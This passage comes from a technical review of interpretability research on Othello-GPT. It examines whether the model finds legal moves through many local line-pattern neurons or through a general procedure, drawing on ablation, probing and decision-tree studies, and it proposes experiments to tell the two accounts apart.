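Lin and colleagues treated each neuron as a detector that is "on" when its activation exceeds a threshold. A detector can make two kinds of mistake, firing without the pattern or staying off when the pattern is there. Precision is the share of firings in which the pattern is present, and recall is the share of the pattern's appearances in which the neuron fires. The F1 score combines them:

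F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A neuron that fires in every position has perfect recall, but if its pattern is present in 5% of positions, its precision is 5% and its F1 is about 0.1. An F1 of 0.99 means roughly two mistakes for every 100 correct firings.

Across 60,000 positions, Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect a set of line patterns with an F1 above 0.99. Such a neuron is on when any pattern in its set is present, and every pattern in the set makes the same square legal. In layers 4 to 6, these neurons cover 75.2% of the 1,036 line patterns. With an F1 threshold of 0.9 and all neurons included, coverage is 90.6%. The total includes 76 patterns on the centre squares, which never occur in a game and so can't have a detector. Excluding them raises the two figures to about 81% and 98%.

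The model therefore seems to contain a nearly complete list of local rules. But the search favoured this result, because the 610 neurons are only those whose patterns all support a single move. Lin and colleagues imposed this restriction because almost every position has some legal move, so a neuron that is always on would otherwise count as an excellent detector for the union of all patterns. But the restriction also excludes any neuron that checks lines for several squares, as a component of a general procedure might.

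The unions can also be large. A neuron that fires whenever C0 is legal, along any line, would qualify because it matches the union of all C0's patterns. Such a neuron is specific to one square but not to one line, and it might only be passing on what earlier neurons computed. The 75.2% amounts to about 780 patterns, which is more than the number of neurons, so some neurons must cover several patterns.

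### Promotion, suppression and clocks

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Lin and colleagues ablated them. For each neuron, they collected games containing at least one of its patterns and measured the change in the model's probabilities. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the move that the patterns make legal fell by 1.5% on average, while the probability of each other square rose by 0.03%. These must be percentage points, since the gains on the other squares then add up to roughly the loss on that move. A typical legal move in Nanda's games had a probability of about 14%, so the average neuron accounted for roughly a tenth of it.

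In layer 7, ablation instead raised the probability of the target move by 15% on average. If this figure is also in percentage points, the increase would about double a typical move's probability. Nearly all of these neurons lower the logit of the move whose patterns they detect.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the model suppresses legal moves it has detected because the training target gives every legal move the same probability. If each line pattern added 2 to a move's logit, a move that flips discs along three lines would be about 55 times as likely as a move that flips discs along one. A last-layer neuron that fires on one of these patterns and subtracts from the logit can correct the excess.

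Suppression also makes the 1.5-point average hard to interpret. When a neuron in layer 5 is removed, layer 7 can compensate by suppressing the move less, as it did when Nanda patched neuron 1393. No later layer can compensate when a neuron in layer 7 is removed. The pattern neurons in the middle layers may therefore contribute more in normal operation than the ablations suggest.

Other neurons follow the move number more closely than the board. Lin and colleagues call these clock neurons, and give neuron 18 of layer 0 as an example. They appear to respond to the encoding of each move's place in the sequence. This could help the model because corners and edges cannot be legal in the first few moves and become more likely later, but Lin and colleagues did not establish how the model uses these neurons. They also noticed that, in the intermediate layers, illegal empty squares next to a disc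 had higher logits than other illegal squares. The model may have learned that a legal move needs an occupied neighbour, though having one does not by itself make a move legal.

Shortcuts like these make it harder to identify a general procedure for legality. Ablating a clock neuron might change predictions at many squares, although the neuron doesn't check any lines. Such widespread changes are therefore a sign that the predictions share a component, but that component need not be part of a general procedure.

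### Turning neurons into rules

Singh and colleagues used decision trees to find out what each neuron responds to. A decision tree sorts positions by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether D1 is YOURS, and predicts the neuron's activation at the end of each path. The questions could be about any of 320 facts: whether each square is MINE, YOURS or EMPTY, where the latest move was, and which discs it flipped. They limited each path to four questions and trained the trees on data from 6,000 games.

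They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average activation)

A tree that always predicted the average would score 0, and a perfect tree would score 1. In layer 5, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons scored above 0.7.

Converting a tree into a rule takes two steps. Otsu's method, which chooses the cut that makes the values within each group as similar as possible, divides the ends of the paths into high and low activations. The answers along each path to a high activation then form an AND, and the neuron's complete rule is the OR of these paths. For a neuron like 1393, one path might be:

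| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is C0 EMPTY? | Yes |
| Is D1 YOURS? | Yes |
| Is E2 EMPTY? | No |
| Is E2 YOURS? | No |

The last two answers together mean that E2 is MINE, so the path simplifies to "C0 EMPTY AND D1 YOURS AND E2 MINE". A researcher can then enter a pattern and get a list of the neurons whose rules it satisfies.

The trees fitted better than a linear model restricted to a few facts, and better than RIPPER, an older rule-learning method. They also overlapped most with the squares that stood out in each neuron's input weights. This overlap is useful evidence because it doesn't depend only on when a neuron fires. It suggests that many of these neurons read the contents of squares directly from the board representation.

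In another experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees in several layers at a time, excluding layer 7. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, and its output distribution changed little. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserve most of what these neurons contribute. But the trees took the true board as input, which supplied some correct information from outside the model. All the neurons without a good tree also kept working as usual.

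### Ablating the neurons for one line

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons for one line matter when a different line makes the move legal. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares pointing towards the middle of the board, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They matched the two for distance from the centre and randomly made one the target and the other the control. Then they found the neurons whose rules fit the target pattern and set them all to zero, both in positions with only the target pattern and in positions with only the control pattern.

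The results improved when they left out the 12 squares around the centre:

| Effect on the move | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares | Target, all 60 | Control, all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average fall in probability (points) | 6.2 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% | 28.7% | 9.4% |
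| Falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% | 19.1% | 6.2% |
| Falls below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 5.8% | 1.5% |

On the outer squares, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in about a third of target cases, over four times as often as in control cases. This is the best causal evidence for line-specific neurons because it covers many squares and the control rules out that the neurons support the square regardless of the line.

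In the other two thirds of target cases, though, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. The selection of positions may partly explain this. Singh and colleagues excluded positions that contained both chosen patterns but did not exclude the square's other patterns, of which there are at least 13. If a third line also made the move legal, a model that used only local rules should still predict it. Backup neurons and compensation in layer 7 could also limit the drop in probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of predicting these moves that they had not found.

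The control results fit a strict version of the local-rules account less well. An average fall of 0.68 in the logit roughly halves the odds of the move, even though the neurons had been chosen for a different line. Some of these neurons probably detect any of several lines. The selection method would also pick up less specific neurons, such as one whose rule requires only that the square is EMPTY, because every pattern for that square satisfies that rule. So lines that lead to the same square seem to share a fair number of neurons.

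Some neurons may also detect lines for more than one square. Singh and colleagues suggest that the 12 squares around the centre gave weaker results because the model treats them more alike. Their control doesn't test this, because it compares different lines leading to one square rather than the same kind of line at different squares. A neuron that checked the same diagonal pattern for both C0 and D0 could pass the test for C0.

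They did record how often an illegal square entered the top N, which was rare. With the target neurons ablated, the top N was still fully legal in 99.8% of cases on the outer squares. But this measure would miss a lot of damage. In one example, the logit of D1 fell from 8.6 to 4.0, which cut its odds to about a hundredth of their previous value, yet D1 still ranked above the illegal squares, which were at 2.2.

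### Local detectors with shared machinery behind them

A model could have perfect local detectors and still use a shared mechanism in earlier layers. A model trained on Sudoku is an example of how the two can coexist. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions and found 91 neurons in its last MLP that each fire when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. Each of the 81 cells has one or two of these neurons.

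When Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill, the correct digit's probability fell by 0.59 on average. On the same boards, the logit for another cell with one possible digit rose slightly, by 0.66. This separation is much cleaner than in Othello-GPT and, taken alone, would suggest that the model solves Sudoku with a separate rule for each cell.

Just before the last MLP, the correct digit already ranks first among the nine options for its cell in 98.77% of cases. The neurons raise the logits of all nine options equally, so they affect when the model fills a cell but not which digit it chooses. Attention heads in the middle layers help choose the digit, and each serves many cells. For example, one head covers three columns and lowers the logits of digits that a column already contains. Ablating any one of three such heads raised the logits of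 illegal digits in its region by between 0.94 and 1.69.

Othello-GPT could have a similar arrangement, in which earlier components compute which YOURS discs are flanked and in which direction, and a pattern neuron combines that result with whether a particular square is EMPTY. The neuron's F1 would be just as high as if it checked every disc directly, because the intermediate result depends on the same discs. For many neurons, the match between the trees and the input weights is evidence against this arrangement, as is the match between neuron 1393's weights and the three squares of its pattern. This evidence is weaker for longer lines, where an intermediate result would save the most computation.

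A pattern that flanks n discs has n + 2 conditions, so a tree path with four questions can't represent one that flanks three or more. That leaves out 440 of the 1,036 patterns. A tree might still fit a neuron that detects one of these patterns reasonably well by omitting a condition that usually holds, but its rule would be incomplete. Lin and colleagues compared neurons with whole patterns, so their coverage figures don't have this limit.

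The function of the 1,135 neurons in layer 5 with an R² of 0.7 or less is also unclear. Singh and colleagues suggest that some may depend on longer conditions or on continuous quantities, and that some computations may be spread over several neurons or attention heads. These neurons could implement further local rules, part of a general procedure, or something unrelated to legality.

One way to look for hidden rules is to first break the activations into more specific features. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studied a 6-layer model of Othello on a 6×6 board and replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are usually active at once. This barely changed the model's accuracy. Zhang then fitted trees of up to ten questions to the features, using about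 700 facts about the game.

In the first layer, 58.1% of the features had a tree with an F1 above 0.99, compared with 1.8% in the last layer. About 71% of the last layer's features had a tree with an F1 above 0.9, but Zhang considers most of those trees too complicated for a person to understand. Of the 800 features that were enough to keep the last layer's accuracy, only two had a tree with an F1 above 0.99. Zhang argues that early layers record simple facts, while later ones combine checks in several directions and are hard to describe with short rules.

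Zhang also suggests that the trees of Singh and colleagues fitted less well because single neurons mix several features. This may be true, but the two projects used different scores, and Zhang's cleanest features are in early layers, not in the layers that compute legal moves. The low figure for the last layer may also come from the choice of facts. Zhang's list includes the number and spatial distribution of legal moves, but apparently not whether a particular square is legal. A feature for the legality of one square would be easy to describe in words but would still need a large tree, because it is an OR over many lines. Zhang reaches a similar conclusion about the features in general, because more powerful classifiers helped little and 13% of the transcoder features seemed to need facts that were missing from the list.

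The pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 can influence the prediction through layer 7's attention, without adding to the logits directly. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) removed from the residual stream in layer 7 everything that layers 1 to 6 had added, leaving only the stream after layer 0 and the output of layer 7's own attention heads. The top-1 error rate rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%, although an F1 score for the full set of legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961.

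### How the board itself is computed

The phrase "bag of heuristics" also refers to a separate claim about how Othello-GPT works out the board from the list of moves. Evidence for this claim doesn't settle how the model computes legality. A network could work out the board using hundreds of rough rules and then find legal moves with a general procedure, or it could track the board in a uniform way and check each line separately.

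The simplest part is telling EMPTY squares from occupied ones. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note from Lin and colleagues' project, traces this to layer 0. For each of the 60 playable squares, one MLP neuron fires when a player has just moved there, and its output marks the square as occupied. Attention head 2 supplies the square played one move earlier, and head 3 supplies the one played two moves earlier. Other heads attend to all the earlier moves of one player and could supply the remaining squares, but the note includes no test of this.

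This circuit combines neurons that are specific to squares with head 2, which does the same job whichever square the previous move used. Zhang showed that the corresponding features in the 6×6 model affect predictions. When Zhang swapped the feature for the actual move with the feature for a different move, the probability of a square that was legal only after the different move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

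Colours are harder because discs flip. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note from the project, describes a rule that neuron 421 of layer 1 carries out:

A4 was just played AND B4 is occupied AND C4 is occupied → shift B4, C4 and D4 towards YOURS

The rule is a reasonable guess because a disc at A4 often flips discs in the column below, which then belong to the next player's opponent. Three attention heads carry information about whether either player has already played B4. If B4 is still empty, neuron 377 of layer 0 fires and inhibits neuron 421.

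The guess can be wrong, because a move at A4 may flip discs along other lines but not along the column. In 13 of 50 sampled games, B4 or C4 didn't become YOURS. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty, and neuron 421 correctly stayed off. In the other seven, at least one of the squares was MINE and the neuron fired anyway, but the board reading was right again by layer 4 at the latest. In the position where the rule was first noticed, it explained only 20 to 25% of the change in the model's reading of C4.

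Lin and colleagues add that the A4 rule doesn't carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. They also saw readings of squares go back and forth over layers 0 to 4, as expected if many imperfect rules were adding up. Unlike a line pattern, which guarantees that a move is legal, the A4 rule is a heuristic that is useful but sometimes wrong.

He et al. traced one step more exactly in their smaller model. In one game, three consecutive moves had placed a white, a black and a white disc in a line, and an MLP feature in layer 1 represented the flip of the middle disc. The feature's three largest inputs corresponded to the three moves, and the MLP combined them like a logical AND. They also traced how attention in layer 2 copied information about older parts of the board from earlier moves. One head copied from the current player's moves, and another copied from the opponent's moves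 and exchanged MINE and YOURS.

Maar proposes that copying of this kind happens throughout Othello-GPT. In what Maar calls the Previous Color Circuit, attention heads copy forward the colour that each disc had at earlier moves. They give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. The result is roughly a weighted average, which can correct mistakes the model made about the board at a single move.

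To test this, Maar reduced the input of the attention layers to a few directions, mainly those for MINE, YOURS and FLIPPED, used a probe to read disc colours from the output, and compared them with the colours read from the unmodified layers. Over 64,000 games, the colours matched 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some layers, squares and stages of the game. Guessing between two colours would give about 50%, so the circuit captures a good part of what attention does, but Maar calls it a rough approximation. The circuit is more uniform than a collection of local rules, although different heads handle different regions of the board.

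Besides copying old colours, the model has to flip the discs that the latest move captured. Maar expected single neurons to do this and found a convincing example. In one game, attention in layer 1 had restored D3 to MINE, the colour it had before the latest move. Neuron 1411 then marked D3 as flipped and changed it to YOURS. Judging by its weights, the neuron seems to detect moves at F5, G6 or H7 that flip discs along the diagonal as far as C2.

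Maar then listed possible rules of this form and assigned neurons to each. Each rule specified the YOURS disc at the end of the line, the direction and the number of discs to flip. For each move, Maar set every neuron to its average activation except those whose rules applied, and checked whether the probe still showed the same flips. This worked no better than setting every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where the method had left many neurons unchanged.

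Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. It is mild because the experiment covered only one family of rules, the criterion for assigning neurons was loose, and Maar had checked the code thoroughly on just one example and could not rule out a bug. Maar's test was also harder than the one by Singh and colleagues, who replaced neurons with decision trees but left all the others running. Maar's selected neurons had to produce the flips without the others.

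## What illegal moves and unfamiliar games reveal

If Othello-GPT learned its rules for legal moves one at a time, it may lack some of them, most likely those for lines that were rare in training. An exact general procedure would have no such gaps, so the model's mistakes are evidence about how it computes legality if researchers can trace them to particular lines.

A missing rule rarely raises the top-1 error rate, because the model can still rank another legal move first. Illegal predictions come from a different fault, such as a rule for C0 that checks for a YOURS disc on D1 but not for a MINE disc beyond it. A low rate of illegal moves is therefore good evidence that few rules fire when they shouldn't, but much weaker evidence that no rules are missing.

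### Three ways to break the rules

Cao and colleagues sort illegal moves into three classes: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that flank nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Each could come from a wrong board or from a wrong reading of a correct one:

| Violation | Possible fault in the board | Possible fault in the legality computation |
|---|---|---|
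| Occupied square | The square counts as EMPTY | A rule doesn't check that the square is EMPTY |
| Nothing flanked | A disc on the line has the wrong colour | A rule ignores part of the line |
| Wrong player | MINE and YOURS are swapped | A rule accepts a line with the two swapped |

In the 1,000 games they had the model generate, Cao and colleagues also recorded p_t, the total probability on illegal moves at each move t. They then combined these values into the chance of at least one illegal move so far:

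1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_t)

This cumulative chance reaches 7.1% by move 58, equivalent to a probability of about 0.13% on illegal moves at each move. It can only grow within a game, so the rise doesn't show that the model gets worse as the game goes on.

The share of these games that actually broke a rule was higher, at 11.5%. The running total is probably lower because it leaves out forfeited turns, after which Garg found far more errors, and averages only over games that are still legal. Neither figure shows which lines the model went wrong on.

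### A signal about the move just played

Cao and colleagues also tested whether linear probes could detect illegal moves from the model's activations. They took positions from randomly generated legal games, replaced the move played with an illegal one, and trained the probes on the residual stream after layer 5. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Another probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three classes of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate for moves to occupied squares.

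Their other detector needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

Here z_t is the residual stream vector for move t. The detector compares the length of each step with the usual length at that point in a legal game, and checks for a change between the four steps before a move and the four that start with it. It treats unusually short steps as a sign of a violation. This gives an AUROC of about 0.68, and the best of eight sparse autoencoders raises it to about 0.75. The detector is weak on the raw activations, where the chosen threshold also flags 37% of legal moves.

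These results don't show how the model finds legal moves, because the signal concerns a move that is already in the input. At that point the model is predicting the next move, so it needs the board state after the previous move but not whether that move was legal. Its training games also contain no illegal moves, so training doesn't reward it for storing a record of legality.

The signal may be a by-product of updating the board. Every legal move flips at least one disc, and the model represents which discs the latest move flipped, so a probe could recognise a move that flanks nothing by the absence of flips. The activations might also change less than usual, which would explain why short steps indicate a violation and why the detector does better on moves that flank nothing (0.76) than on occupied squares (0.60). A model could produce this signal using either a general procedure or local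 rules. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests, such as pushing the activations towards a particular violation, to future work.

### What the missing opening leaves in

To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed games that open with C4 from the training data. The error rate rose from 0.01% to 0.02%. Even if all the extra errors came from those games, their error rate would be only about 0.05%.

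But removing an opening doesn't remove any line patterns. Black's opening move to C4 relies on a white disc on D4 and a black disc on E4. If Black opens with D3 instead, D4 turns black, and White can turn it white again by playing C3. Black can then play C4 using the same three squares. The training set still contains games that start this way, so a model with only local rules could learn the rule it needs for the missing opening.

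Even the resulting board is not new, because Black can reach the same position by playing C4 first and D5 after White's C5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that different move orders can lead to the same board, and say their aim was to rule out memorised sequences. The test shows that the model can work out the board from unfamiliar sequences of moves, but it provides almost no evidence about how the model gets from the board to the legal moves.

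### Detours and repeated boards

Another way to create unfamiliar games is to interfere while the model is playing. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had both of Li and colleagues' main models generate games, but replaced some of their moves with other legal ones. The replacement was either random or the legal move that the model considered least likely. The percentage of games that stayed legal:

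| Model | Replacement | No moves replaced | 1% replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Synthetic | Least likely | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| Championship | Random | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Championship | Least likely | 100 | 70 | 1 | 0 |

The synthetic model's success is less impressive than it looks because the model was trained on random moves, so even its least likely legal move is ordinary in such games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found that playing the least likely moves against chess models worked about as well as playing random ones.

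A stronger attack tried each legal move and played the one after which the model gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Against a model trained on 10 million random chess games, this led the model to make an illegal move or wrongly end the game in 97% of 1,000 games, compared with 52% when the attack played the least likely moves. Yet on ordinary test games, at least 99.7% of this model's moves were legal. A similar search might expose weaknesses in Othello-GPT that random detours miss.

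The championship model fails after very few detours, probably because it represents the board poorly. Even the best nonlinear probe misclassified about six squares per board. But the model also had far fewer games to learn from, and some lines may be rare in expert play, so it may also have failed to learn some rules. The detour results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Baldwin found a milder drop in a model trained on 5 million games in which the players chose the legal move nearest a particular corner 80% of the time. The model's predictions were legal 99.8% of the time on similarly biased games and 98.6% of the time on unbiased ones, so the rate of illegal predictions rose about sevenfold. Baldwin did not examine whether the errors involved lines that the bias had made rare.

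Vafa and colleagues also compared openings that lead to the same board. A model that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after both, where accepting a move means giving it a probability above 1%. The synthetic model scored 0.98 out of 1 and the championship model 0.00. The scoring is strict, since a pair of openings fails if the model treats even one of 30 sampled continuations differently. The championship model may also reject some legal moves because they are bad. The comparison tests board tracking rather than knowledge of the rules, since a model that lacked the rule for one line would wrongly reject the same move after both openings and still pass.

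The companion test is more informative about missing rules. It takes two openings that lead to different boards, and checks whether the model accepts continuations that are legal on only the first board after the first opening and rejects them after the second. A missing rule would make the model reject some legal moves. The synthetic model recognised nearly all of these continuations, with a score that rounds to 1.00, so common gaps are unlikely. The average could still hide gaps on rare lines, and a legal move with a probability just above 1% would count as accepted, although an ordinary one gets about 14%.

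### Boards grouped by their legal moves

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later examined which boards a model treats as similar when it learns something new. The researchers trained their own 12-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games, then gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and compared the model's predictions for other positions.

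If the model treated each board as distinct, its predictions for two different boards should be unrelated, giving a score of 1. The score was 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. Four other types of network also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to group boards by their legal moves.

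This result doesn't favour either account of the legality computation. Any model that predicts legal moves must represent them near its output, so further training can easily make use of them, whichever mechanism produced them. The positions came only from the first ten moves, and all the full openings were different move sequences leading to the same board. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways, which could explain part of the gap.

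The model retains more than a list of legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without the earlier training on Othello games.

In another test, they trained a different type of network, Mamba, to output the whole board. When it got the board wrong, the legal moves on its predicted board were often still exactly right. This suggests that the network is more accurate about the squares that affect legal moves. So a mistake in Othello-GPT's board doesn't by itself explain an illegal prediction. A researcher would also have to check whether the predicted move would be legal on the mistaken board.

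### Sorting errors by line

To tell whether Othello-GPT has gaps in its rules, researchers would need to sort its errors, including the legal moves it misses, by the length of the line and by how often each pattern occurs in training. They would also need to separate errors where the model represents the board incorrectly from errors where it represents the board correctly but misjudges which moves are legal. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

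Balogh and Jelasity's work on chess shows how to separate the two causes. They used a probe to decode the board and checked whether the model's illegal move would have been legal on the decoded board. If so, a wrong board can explain the error. This was the case for 14% of illegal moves by the model trained on 10 million random games, and 39% by one trained on 500,000. Both figures are surprisingly low, because the errors came from an attack that chose moves specifically to make the probe misread the board.

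These results seem to show that in most errors the model represented the board correctly but derived the wrong move from it. However, the probe used the last layer, where the model has nearly finished choosing its move, and Balogh and Jelasity themselves conclude that the decoded board has little influence on the predictions. A better test for Othello-GPT would decode the board from the middle layers, where edits show that the model uses it.

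Without this separation, errors on long lines could be misleading. After layer 5, a linear probe reads about 99.4% of squares correctly. If the remaining errors are independent and reflect mistakes in the model's internal board, a line pattern of three squares contains at least one wrong square 1.8% of the time, and a pattern of eight squares 4.7% of the time. Even a perfect general procedure would then make more errors on long lines, because more squares can be wrong. Long lines are probably also rarer in random games, so a fair test of rarity should compare patterns of the same length.

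The starting position's symmetry allows a further check. Reflecting the board across either long diagonal, or rotating it by 180 degrees, leaves the starting position unchanged, so the pattern C0, D1, E2 has three copies (A2, B3, C4; F7, E6, D5; and H5, G4, F3) that are just as common in random games. If the model misses legal moves much more often on one copy than on the others, even when it represents the board correctly, rarity can't be the reason. Irregular differences like this across many patterns would suggest that the model learned separate rules for them.

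Such an analysis needs many errors. The 58,992 positions that Garg checked contain only about 35 illegal top predictions, far too few to sort by 960 patterns. At the same rate, collecting 10,000 such errors would take about 280,000 games, equal to 1.4% of the number used to train the model.

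## Experiments that could tell the two accounts apart

Researchers can choose which lines to test by editing the board, changing the training games or building a comparison network. This finds gaps in Othello-GPT's rules faster than waiting for it to make mistakes. Parts of several of the seven experiments proposed below have already been done.

### Leaving a line pattern out of training

This experiment tests whether a model can apply what it learned to a line it never saw in training. A researcher would pick a pattern, say C0 EMPTY, D1 YOURS and E2 MINE, train a new model on games without it, and then put the pattern on the board. A model that uses a general procedure should give C0 about as much probability as any other legal move, while one that learned separate local rules should give it about as little as an illegal move, as long as no other line makes C0 legal.

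Cutting each game off immediately after the move that creates the pattern is a better way to filter the data than removing whole games. The model still learns to predict that move, but never trains on a position where the pattern is present. If the researcher removed only the games in which someone plays C0 along this diagonal, the pattern would still come up in other games, but nobody would ever play C0 next, so the model would learn that C0 is illegal in those positions. Removing every game that contains the pattern would also remove the move that creates it from the data, and the model would learn to avoid that move even though it is legal.

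Shorter games mean fewer late positions, which could hurt the model regardless of the missing line. To control for this, a second model would be trained on games that stop when F7 is EMPTY, E6 is YOURS and D5 is MINE. This is the same pattern after a half turn of the board, and it is equally common in random games. Each model would see the pattern the other lacks, so if they use local rules, the first should miss C0 and the second should miss F7.

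An edit is useful for this test because it changes one disc to complete the pattern while the move list stays familiar. The researcher should also try ordinary games that lead to the pattern, since an imprecise edit could itself cause a failure. Edits failed in Brodjian and colleagues' variant with fixed colours, but they are unlikely to fail in the same way here, because the colours of D1 and E2 matter for many other lines.

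The main confound is overlap between rules. Three longer patterns start at C0 and run along the same diagonal, and a loosely tuned rule for one of them might also respond to the missing short one. A stricter experiment would remove all four patterns from the training games. If the model still predicted C0, separate rules could hardly explain it. A failure would be harder to interpret because a transformer probably needs its own copy of the check for each place on the board. It could have a very regular set of copies and lack only the one that no training game required. A failure would therefore show that the model doesn't generalize to new lines, but not that its components share nothing.

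Two published experiments with similar designs point in different directions. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, trained GPT-2 to add two numbers from 0 to 99. It got every test sum right when they chose the test sums at random. When they withheld the 441 sums in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, less than 5% of the data, accuracy on those sums fell sharply. They conclude that transformers do arithmetic by relying on similar cases from training. But they count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of basic rules that a training set can easily cover, and a model that used a list of 960 line rules would qualify. They contrast rules with remembered cases, whereas both accounts of Othello-GPT involve rules.

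Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess model with 270 million parameters after removing positions that can arise only when a pawn has turned into another piece, such as boards with three white queens or boards where one player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. The model's moves were always legal on ordinary test positions and legal about 97% of the time on these two kinds of removed position. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal. However, every piece on those boards still moves in a way that the model had seen from that square. The result therefore resembles Othello-GPT's success on unreachable boards, and a collection of local rules could produce it.

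### Holding the pattern neurons still

The second proposal needs no new training. It uses an edit that keeps a move legal but changes which pattern makes it legal, as in the earlier example where C0's line grows from three squares to four. The researcher holds the new pattern's neurons off, at their values from before the edit, and lets everything else respond. If the model has only local rules, it should stop predicting C0 as a legal move, because the old pattern's neurons turn off and the new pattern's neurons can't turn on. If it uses a general procedure that doesn't rely on those neurons, it should still predict C0 as legal.

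Holding all of C0's pattern neurons fixed would not tell the two accounts apart, because under either one the old pattern's neurons would stay on and keep the model predicting C0 as legal.

To turn the result into a number, the researcher needs to know how much the new pattern normally contributes. The edit itself can't provide this, because C0 is legal both before and after it and its logit barely changes. A third board, on which neither pattern is present, provides the comparison:

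| Board | C0 | D1 | E2 | F3 | Is C0 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | EMPTY | YOURS | MINE | MINE | Yes, through three squares |
| Edited | EMPTY | YOURS | YOURS | MINE | Yes, through four squares |
| Reference | EMPTY | YOURS | YOURS | EMPTY | No |

The total effect is C0's logit on the edited board minus its logit on the reference board. The remaining effect is the same difference when the new pattern's neurons can't respond on the edited board. Then:

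mediated share = 1 − (remaining effect / total effect)

Suppose C0's logit is 8.6 on the edited board and 2.2 on the reference board, which are typical values for a legal and an illegal move. The total effect is 6.4. If holding the neurons fixed lowers the logit on the edited board to 3.8, the remaining effect is 1.6 and the mediated share is 1 − 1.6/6.4 = 0.75. Three quarters of the new pattern's effect on the logit would depend on those neurons.

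The closest existing data come from the ablations by Singh and colleagues, which lowered the logit on the outer squares by an average of 1.85 for the target line and 0.68 for the control. With a total effect of 6.4, these falls would correspond to shares of about 0.29 and 0.11. The conversion is rough because the 6.4 comes from a single position.

A high share would not settle the question, because the neurons might only pass on a result that a general procedure computed earlier. The researcher would therefore repeat the measurement for other lines and squares with the same neurons held still. If the model uses local rules, the share should be high for one pattern, or a few, and near zero elsewhere. Self-repair could also make the share too low, if layer 7 suppresses C0 less after the neurons are held still. Fixing layer 7's neurons at the values they have on the edited board would remove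 that part of the compensation.

### Sorting edits by rarity and length

The third proposal is to create every line pattern by editing and see which ones fail. Testing 100 boards for each of the 960 patterns takes 96,000 edits, a small job for a model of this size. On each board, the new pattern should be the only one that makes its square legal. A good score is the gap between that square's logit and the average logit of the other legal moves.

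If the model learned each local rule separately, the gap should grow with rarity, because the rules for rare patterns get less training. With a general procedure, rarity should make little difference among patterns of the same length. Length might still matter, because a procedure that steps along a line could run out of layers on long runs, but this should then happen at all squares.

The board's symmetry allows a stricter comparison. The 960 patterns fall into 256 groups, and the patterns within each group are equally common and are reflections or rotations of one another. Uneven results within a group would suggest that the model learned separate rules for those patterns.

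The edits may be less accurate for rare patterns. Few ordinary positions are one disc away from a line of six YOURS discs, so the researcher would often have to change several squares. A failure should count against the legality computation only if a probe decodes the whole line as intended. Even if the model handled every line correctly, it could still be using a complete list of local rules. The breakdown of illegal moves by Cao and colleagues doesn't separate results by line, so it can't replace this test.

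### Replacing the legality layers with written rules

Another proposed experiment would replace the later layers with human-readable rules. The researcher would decode the board with probes after a middle layer, use the rules to calculate a logit for every square, and compare the results with the model's predictions on edited boards.

The exact rules of Othello would fit either account, so a useful test would compare how well different sets of rules predict the model's imperfections, such as legal moves that get too little probability. One set would be a template with a strength for each combination of 8 directions and 6 run lengths, or 48 numbers. Another would give each of the 960 patterns its own strength. Both would need a correction for moves that flip discs along several lines, because the model evens those out. If the template predicts the imperfections on new boards nearly as well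 as the full list does, the computation is regular, which is one mark of generality. If the full list does much better, the model applies different rules in different places on the board.

Singh and colleagues have done part of this by replacing neurons with decision trees, but they used ordinary boards. Edited boards are a harder test because a tree fitted to ordinary games may depend on a square that usually goes with the pattern but isn't part of it, and an edit can change one without the other. Trees that used probe readings from the model instead of the true board performed about as well, so a replacement that uses only information from inside the model looks feasible.

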